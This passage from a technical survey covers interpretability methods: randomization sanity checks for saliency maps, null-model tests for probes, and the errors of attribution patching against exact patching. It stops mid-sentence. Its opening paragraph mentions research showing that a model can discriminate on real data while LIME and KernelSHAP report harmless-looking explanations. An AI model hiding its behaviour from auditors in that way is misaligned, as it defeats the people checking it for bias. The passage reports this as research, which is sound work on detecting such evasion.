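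Training can also make two methods wrong in the same way. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real data while LIME and KernelSHAP both give harmless-looking explanations. This works because both methods test the model on unrealistic inputs, where it can behave differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues were not trying to hide a model's behavior, and their random-feature test gives no sign of this problem. But even if the scores from their networks are right, they describe the retrained network and don't show what the original network was doing when the methods disagreed about it.

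## Randomization tests of saliency methods

Two saliency maps can agree simply because both trace the outlines in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the maps of several popular methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no network or training data. The outline of a bird in a saliency map therefore does not establish that the network recognised the bird by its shape, since an edge detector draws the same outline without recognising anything.

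Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to detect such maps. Each destroys what a network has learned and checks whether the maps change. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one, its maps can't help find faults in the network.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The first test checks whether the maps depend on the weights:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
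2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

This version is called cascading randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights, which shows how much the maps depend on each layer. They ran the cascade in 17 stages on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and layer by layer on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

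They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one between the scores and one between their absolute values, where −3 counts the same as 3. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To see what values unrelated maps produce, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a value well above zero means that two maps are alike.

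The second test checks whether the maps depend on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled "2", and trained a new network of the same design until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

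### Results by method

The tests also include GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. Guided Backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass, except that it also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which makes the pictures cleaner. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

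| Method | Randomized weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| IG and gradient×input | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | no change | some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The most worrying example is a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights, so a doctor could not tell from the second map that the network was untrained.

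Whether IG and gradient×input pass the test depends on the measure. The shape of the bird was still visible in their maps after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation of the absolute scores, SSIM and the similarity of the edges all remained high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why the outline survives

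Gradient×input and IG each include an input factor, xᵢ and xᵢ − x′ᵢ respectively, that is the same for every network. The example below uses gradient×input to score a picture with four black pixels of value 0 and four white pixels of value 1.

| Network | Scores of the black pixels | Scores of the white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, −1, −3 |
| Randomized | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −4, −1, 2 |

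The Spearman correlation between the two rows is only 0.03, with tied pixels sharing their average rank. With absolute values it rises to 0.92, because in both rows every white pixel outranks every black one. The gradients are very different, but someone who looks only at the magnitude of the scores sees the same white shape on a black background in both rows. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied real images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when the image was mostly black.

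This isn't necessarily a flaw in IG, because a pixel that equals the baseline should score zero for both networks. In a 2018 reply to the first such results, Sundararajan and Taly showed that IG passes the cascading test when the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). The signs should be kept, since they show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. But many saliency maps display absolute values, so their users see the version that hardly changes under randomization.

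Outlines can also come from the architecture. A convolutional network slides a filter, a small set of weights, over the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In an evenly coloured area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs differs, so the gradient can change there and produce an outline.

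The gradient of an untrained filter can mark an edge. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, continuing unchanged on both sides, and the filter computes −2 times the left neighbour, minus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the right neighbour. The result is negative in the flat areas and positive only at the two pixels that meet at the step. If negative results are set to zero, the gradient of the sum is (0, 0, −2, −3, 1, 2, 0, 0), which is nonzero only around the edge. With other weights, the flat areas may have a constant nonzero gradient.

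Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that deeper networks work in a similar way, but this account doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation failed while the gradient passed. To explain this, they cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, even for networks with random weights.

### IG without the input factor

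If the input factor preserves the outline, removing it should make the outline disappear. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by computing IG with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from about the third stage of the cascade, while the maps with it still showed the object. SSIM was almost twice as high with the factor as without. Removing the factor also made DeepLIFT and several other methods sensitive to the weights. Guided Backpropagation has no such factor, so its failure must have a different cause.

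Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on BERT, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. IG's scores changed completely after randomization, even with the input factor. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. IG scores every number, and the user adds the scores to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, and the lists have no visible structure that could survive as an outline.

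They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. That conclusion depends on the similarity measure, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes signs into account, for text. When they computed Spearman correlations, the values were close to zero after randomization for both images and text. On the same network, IG on images therefore fails the randomization test when similarity is measured by SSIM but passes when it is measured by rank correlation.

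Randomizing the weights can also disturb the calculation of IG. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tracked infidelity, the squared error between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. For IG on Inception, it rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million midway through the cascade. They think random weights make the network's function rougher, so a sum over a limited number of steps no longer approximates the integral well. Larger outputs may also explain some of the rise. Either way, part of the difference between the maps of trained and randomized models may be numerical error.

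### Changing the task or the network

An unchanged map is suspicious only if the correct map should have changed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the correct map often shouldn't change for standard image collections. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The random network's output depends on the digit's strokes, as the trained network's does, so a map that highlights them may be right for both.

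In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. If S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, the effect of training on the map is

effect = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The original test is the special case in which t can only be a natural task, such as naming the digit.

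They then designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from that of a random one:

- In half of the digit pictures they deleted the bottom half, and the network had to tell complete digits from incomplete ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy.
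- They pasted two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso's group of classes determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77 percent.

Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks in all three cases. In the last two, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object. This was the shape or the digit in one case, depending on the network's task, and the espresso rather than the baboon in the other. An untrained network and one trained only on ordinary photographs had positive scores on both halves of the pair.

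Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, a kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues warned against. But a few clear examples are enough for their main point, because if Guided Backpropagation were independent of the weights, its maps could not have changed in any task. The examples don't make the X-ray maps any more useful, because those looked the same for the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that a test both methods can pass may be too weak a basis for choosing between them.

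The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that locate and name the objects in a photograph. Using 15 detections, they scored each combination of network and method out of 7 for how much its maps changed when the network was randomized. They awarded points, for instance, if the map no longer looked like an edge detector's output or no longer highlighted only the object in question.

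| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | IG |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Both methods got the same scores with SmoothGrad. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. However, the Guided Backpropagation result on EfficientDet-D0 has a simple explanation. This detector contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative gradients to remove and reduces to the plain gradient.

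SSIM missed a change in the maps for Faster R-CNN. With random weights, Guided Backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns were similar, even though the pattern had moved across the image. The paper says in one place that every method passed and in another that Faster R-CNN failed. Such contradictions are hard to avoid without a set threshold for how much a map must change.

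Their scoring also shows why normalization matters. One criterion was whether the range of the scores changed, which they judged before rescaling the maps, whereas Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling turns scores of (4, 2, −1) and (0.04, 0.02, −0.01) into the same map, so it would hide the effect of a randomization that shrank all the scores a hundredfold. A method could therefore fail the test on the rescaled scores and pass it on the raw ones.

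### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in the cascading test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions with the highest scores and measured how far the network's output fell, both methods did much better than the gradient, gradient×input and IG. They trace part of the contradiction to SSIM, which for two patches A and B is

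SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of the scores in a patch, σ² is their variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, which is positive if their scores tend to rise and fall together, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the two patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second fraction becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero when the scores vary a lot. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance is not negative, no map can do better than one with zero covariance, so noise gets the best score. Rescaling the maps doesn't change this.

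Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps explain why the gradient did so well in the test. Even a method that returned new random numbers each time, regardless of the network, could pass. A changed map shows that a method depends on the weights only if the method gives the same map every time it is run on the same network, as the gradient and IG from a fixed baseline do. Maps from SmoothGrad and IG from a noise baseline vary between runs, so these methods need to be run twice on the unchanged network as a control, to see how much the maps differ.

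A score can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Suppose a faulty program computes IG for a function of two features and then swaps their scores. For min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, it would return (0.3, 1) instead of (1, 0.3). The swapped scores depend on the weights exactly as much as the correct ones, so the faulty program passes whenever IG passes. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, though the rest of Binder and colleagues' argument casts doubt on whether they are necessary.

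### What randomization leaves in place

In the cascading test, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. The network at each stage is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the randomized layers. If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, the output can't depend on it either, whatever the weights in g. An accurate method must give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

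Binder and colleagues took VGG-16, an image classifier, kept its layers up to the twelfth and randomized the others with five different seeds. They then computed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps. The surface of a lake and the grass were irrelevant in both the original and the new maps, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron in the first randomized layer receives equal numbers of large and small activations, with each large one at least ten times as big as any small one. Its new weights are random, with a mean of zero. If the large activations together raise the neuron's sum, the small ones outweigh them at most about 3 percent of the time. So regions that strongly activate the lower layers will usually dominate the map, whatever the upper weights are.

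Some networks barely change when a layer is randomized. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past a layer unaltered and add them to its output. Near a given input, the network is then roughly a sum,

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where only A depends on the random weights θ. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map also stayed nearly the same, and most of it came from the part that had passed through the skip connection. A method that produced a very different map would have scored better in the test while describing the network worse.

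They conclude that researchers should use the test only to establish whether randomization affects the maps, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. They propose two repairs, comparing only features that the lower layers respond to and leaving out whatever passes through a skip connection. Both have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose its generality. They also think randomizing from the bottom up may behave differently, since it removes the strong activations first, but they didn't test this.

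Three papers from 2026 show that the choices still vary. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues but still compares methods by how little their attributions resemble the originals after the last three layers of VGG16 are randomized. Two of its own methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, have the lowest similarity, which the paper takes as a sign of strong dependence on "the model's actual decision process". Low similarity can't support this, because noise would also produce it. The paper's analysis of why another of its methods, SplitLRP, hardly reacted to the random layers is more useful. It traces this failure to exploding gradients during backpropagation, which leave the weights of the last layers with almost no effect.

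*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a cascade for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. It compares absolute scores because the original and randomized maps may follow different sign conventions. IG seemed not to change in 2018 when absolute scores were compared. The cascade also leaves several trained parts of ViT-B/16 in place, including weights that help determine which image patches exchange information, so that network is not fully random even at the last stage.

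*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a better standard for judging whether maps differ enough to pass. It applies IG to a weather model similar to GraphCast and to five copies with fully random weights, then compares the random copies' maps with each other as well as with the trained model's. The random models' maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. The maps' spatial patterns also had almost no similarity to the input, so the input factor can't have dominated. IG therefore passes, although the test still only concerns whether the maps depend on the weights.

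### Null models for other methods

Comparisons with random networks are also useful for methods that don't score features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Among thousands of regions, some will correlate with anything by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

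The paper lists similar results from neural networks with random weights, in which researchers have found apparently meaningful features, circuits and even whole algorithms. It proposes treating such findings as statistical claims and testing them against a null model, a version of the network without the mechanism in question. The null model can have random weights throughout or in only one block, or it can be a partly trained copy. Researchers can also rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels. These options address different questions, so researchers should report which one they used.

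The test needs a number T that measures how well an explanation fits. The researcher computes it for the real network, applies the same method to B null models, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network beats all 20 null models, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that no false discoveries of this kind can survive a comparison with fully random networks. That is too strong, since a test at the 5 percent level still gives a false positive in up to one in twenty cases where there is no real effect.

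Its experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to extract information from a network's activations. The first probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. It beat random guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than those trained on the randomized copies only at the middle layers.

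A third probe predicted the coordinates of places from how the language model Pythia-160m represents their names. The null models had random weights everywhere except in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, which were kept from the trained model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe could still explain 38 percent after the last random layer. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained network. In all three cases, much of what a probe finds is already in the tokens, and comparing with random networks separates this from what the trained layers add.

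This test is less suitable for attribution scores. The paper suggests letting T be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions, but an accurate method should be accurate for any network, including random ones. For a linear function with random weights, gradient×input exactly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero. T is then 1 for the real function and for every null model, so p is 1, the worst possible result, even though the scores are perfect. The test can show that training produced something that random networks lack, but not that the scores are right.

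A null model can also keep the trained weights and randomize which parts of the network are used. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. It identifies a circuit of six of the network's 16 attention heads. With the other heads switched off, the circuit reaches an AUC of 0.953, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the classes. The paper then tests 200 random sets of six heads from the same trained network in the same way. They average 0.869, and 8 of them match or beat the circuit. By the formula above, p is 9/201, or about 0.045.

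That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but there are 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16. If the sample is representative, around 320 of those sets do at least as well as the circuit. The paper also argues for the circuit because its heads can be cleanly interpreted as a source, a relay and a readout, while those in random sets generally can't. The comparison of AUCs can't confirm this, because it measures how well the heads classify jets, not the role of each head.

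## Attribution patching compared with exact interventions

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, so testing them all on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs, which is manageable. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 connections between GPT-2 Small's components, and testing them all on the same prompts takes more than 3 million runs. Chinchilla has billions of neuron activations, so testing each one takes too much compute even on a single prompt.

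Attribution patching needs only three passes per prompt pair. A forward pass on the original prompt saves the activations, a forward pass on the other prompt supplies the replacements, and a backward pass through the original run gives the gradients. The amount of computation therefore hardly depends on the number of components.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then patch them exactly, starting from the top. False negatives are more serious than overestimates, because one exact run reveals an overestimate, but nobody tests a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

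### One component, patched in steps

In the worked example, min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2, patching x1 from 2 to 0 has an exact effect of −1, but attribution patching estimates 0 because the gradient with respect to x1 is zero at x1 = 2.

The estimate improves if we take the gradient at several points between the original and replacement activations. With five equal steps, x1 falls by 0.4 each time. The steps start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by −0.4 and adding the results gives −0.8. Using the gradients at the end of each step gives −1.2. For this function, the error with m steps is at most 2/m, so both estimates approach −1 as the steps get smaller. This method is IG applied to a single component, with the replacement activation as the baseline.

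### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the false negatives involved attention. At each position in the text, an attention head compares a query with keys from that position and every earlier one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much information the head copies from each position. When one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the softmax is nearly flat, so small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

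If only one key changes, its attention weight follows the curve 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s measures how well the key matches the query compared with the other keys. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If patching the key lowers s to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.03. The estimate can also be too high. Going from s = 0 to s = 6 raises the weight by about 0.5, but the slope at s = 0 is 0.25, which gives an estimated rise of 1.5.

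To repair this, Kramár and colleagues compute the softmax again with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimated effect = Σₖ (patched weightₖ − original weightₖ) × ∂m/∂weightₖ

In the example, the estimate would use the exact change of −0.995. Repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. The repair greatly reduced the number of false negatives among attention components in the largest Pythia model, though it can't correct errors that arise further downstream.

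### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by contributing to the final calculation of the logits, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. When these effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

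Kramár and colleagues deal with this by repeating the backward pass once for each of the L layers, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. Their method, GradDrop, adds up the absolute values of the L estimates. It then divides by L − 1 rather than L because one estimate drops the component's own layer and so misses the direct effect.

Suppose the network in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one later layer. The estimate is 1.00 when that layer is dropped, 0 when the component's own layer is dropped, and 0.01 when any of the other ten is dropped. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, but any score well above 0.01 would make the component more likely to be tested.

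The evidence for cancellation comes partly from three neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model whose low estimates GradDrop corrected. The model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect if an opposing indirect effect cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have another explanation, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

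Even with these repairs, an important component may still be missing from the top of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random sets of the remaining components and compare the effects of sets that contain a given component with those of sets that don't. They use the differences to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper bound on the effect of any missed component. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are patched together.

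### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient itself. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), takes its multipliers from layer-wise relevance propagation:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from a modified backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which a normalization layer rescales its input. The method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

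Activation functions are one place where RelP differs from the gradient. Many language models use GELU, which multiplies a number x by a factor Φ(x) that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gradient accounts for how Φ(x) changes with x, while RelP treats Φ(x) as constant, so its multiplier is GELU(x)/x, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve.

The same idea applied to min(x1, 1) at x1 = 2 gives a slope of 1/2. For a replacement activation of 0, the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which equals the true effect. For a replacement activation of 1, the true effect is 0 because the function is flat between 1 and 2. The estimate is −0.5, while ordinary attribution patching correctly gives 0. The line from the origin suits a replacement near zero, but only experiments can show whether it suits replacements from other prompts.

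Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect-object identification, a standard task for studying circuits. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and the replacement activations come from a prompt with the two names swapped. They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

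With a correlation of 0.006, the estimates were useless for finding the important MLP layers. Halving every estimate would leave the correlation of 0.956 unchanged, so the sizes of those estimates could still be wrong. The gains were smaller for attention layer outputs. Users also have to choose suitable propagation rules for each architecture, whereas attribution patching uses the gradient as it is.

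### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang start from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and further terms. Attribution patching keeps only the slope, so its error is

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the gradient changes. For an activation that is a single number a, the first term is ½ × m″(a) × δ². Computing this term takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require writing out the whole matrix. Adding it to the estimate removes the largest part of the error if δ is small enough.

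For a large δ, the correction can increase the error. If m = a³ and the activation is patched from 1 to −1, the exact effect is −2. The gradient at 1 is 3 and δ is −2, so attribution patching gives −6. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12, and the corrected estimate is +6. Zhang and Wang address this by dividing the patch into K equal steps and applying the correction at each.

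| Estimate for a³ from 1 to −1 | Result | Distance from −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −6 | 4 |
| Corrected, one step | 6 | 8 |
| Corrected, two steps | 0 | 2 |
| Corrected, four steps | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to a quarter, as their theorem predicts for smooth functions. The function min(x1, 1) isn't smooth. Its second derivative at x1 = 2 is zero, so the correction adds nothing and the estimate stays at 0.

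The correction term also yields a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score despite the fact that a high value is bad:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. In the cubic example it is 12/6 = 2, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. If the estimate is exactly zero, as for min(x1, 1), the score counts as infinite.

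In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. This is acceptable for a filter because correcting an estimate that was already good wastes little.

### Errors in trained models

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: indirect-object identification, continuing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and completing factual statements. For the last two tasks, the replacement activations came from the same prompt with one token replaced at random.

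The reported error is the average over the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the table, IG moves one attention head at a time and uses ten steps. Five corrections require the same number of backward passes as IG.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
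| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, later years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, IG reduced the error from 18.07 to 3.30 percent, and five corrections reduced it to 2.97 percent. On Pythia-410M, one correction overshot, as in the cubic example, and more than doubled the error. Five corrections and IG performed about equally well on seven of the nine tasks where Zhang and Wang could run both, and the corrections did better on the other two.

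The results for factual statements are puzzling. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, IG for a single head should converge on the exact effect with enough steps, yet errors of 41 and 64 percent remain after ten. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, 35 steps gave an error of 18.47 percent, no better than the 17.26 percent with ten. Either the function is too irregular for even 35 steps, or the estimates and the exact measurements refer to slightly different interventions. The published figures are not enough to tell which, so they are weak evidence about how much of the error in these cases comes from the straight-line approximation.

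Zhang and Wang also argue that the error comes mainly from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But for neurons, another of their results suggests that the activation function causes most of the error. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 percent when they patched neurons before the activation function and 6.2 percent when they patched them after it. Exact patching gives the same effect in both places, as Kramár and colleagues note, and the later estimate differs only in leaving out the activation function.

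### The case of head L4H11

Attribution patching badly underestimates the effect of attention head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Wang describe this head as detecting repeated tokens, such as the second "John". Over 50 prompts, they measured an exact effect of 0.765, which ranks it seventh among the 144 heads, but attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it twenty-seventh. A researcher who ran exact patching only on the top 20 heads from attribution patching would therefore miss L4H11.

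One second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which recovers only about two fifths of the missing effect but moves the head back into the top 20, at twelfth. The reliability score is 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3, so the check would have flagged the head without any exact patching.

L4H11 is an unusual case in this network. The top 20 heads by attribution patching include 95 percent of the true top 20, and one correction raises this to 100 percent. Kendall's tau between the estimated and exact rankings of all 144 heads barely changes, from 0.568 to 0.567. Attribution patching is good enough for roughly identifying the important heads, but a claim that a particular head plays no part requires an exact test.

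### Corrections from a few exact measurements

An exact measurement of one component also shows how far off its estimate was. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. This works only if different components, or the same component on different prompts, have similar errors.

On a single prompt, many components tend to have errors of the same sign. The method exactly patches a small sample of components, drawn evenly from those with high and low estimates, and shifts all the other estimates by the median error in the sample. If the sampled errors are −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3 and −2.0, the shift is −0.2. The mean would be −0.56, which is too large a shift for most components because it includes one extreme error. The method uses the rest of its budget to exactly patch the components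 with the largest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when they used the same amount of computing to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. This gain is modest and can become a loss if the errors don't share a sign, because the sample leaves fewer measurements for the largest estimates.

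Attribution patching tends to make similar errors for a given component across prompts, so exact measurements on earlier prompts can correct the component's estimated average effect on later ones. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual statements by 75 to 79 percent, without any exact patching on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that within a few thousand prompts, the method saves as much computation as the initial measurements required.

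The correction depends on the sign of a component's error, but the choice of which components to patch exactly depends only on the error's size. If a component's error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the others, the average error is zero and there is nothing to correct. But the estimate is still off by 0.5 on every prompt, so the component is a good candidate for an exact test.

### A robot model with unrelated results

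The two patching methods can also disagree almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", naming an absent object or deleting the text. They then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured how far the predicted movements were from those in a recorded demonstration.

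| Model | Correlation of the effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For π0.5, the correlation of 0.089 is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49). Some of the worst errors occurred when the instruction reversed a direction. In four layers, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found effects between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to only 0.251.

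Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate between the early layers and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers across a threshold. They didn't test either explanation, and the two models differ in too many ways to show why attribution patching has trouble with only one of them. They also patched only some layers exactly and relied on attribution patching for the rest, so the unchecked parts of their maps of where π0.5 uses language deserve little trust.

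### Single components, connections and whole circuits

The errors for L4H11 and π0.5 are approximation errors. Once a researcher has fixed the component, prompt, replacement activation and output measure, there is one correct effect, and running the patched network gives it. A different replacement activation may have a different exact effect, but the estimate is still wrong for the intervention it was supposed to predict. The gap between attribution patching and exact patching on min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 is also an approximation error.

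Some methods that look like better approximations estimate a different quantity. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues used to prune networks, scores the connections between components. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the estimate is

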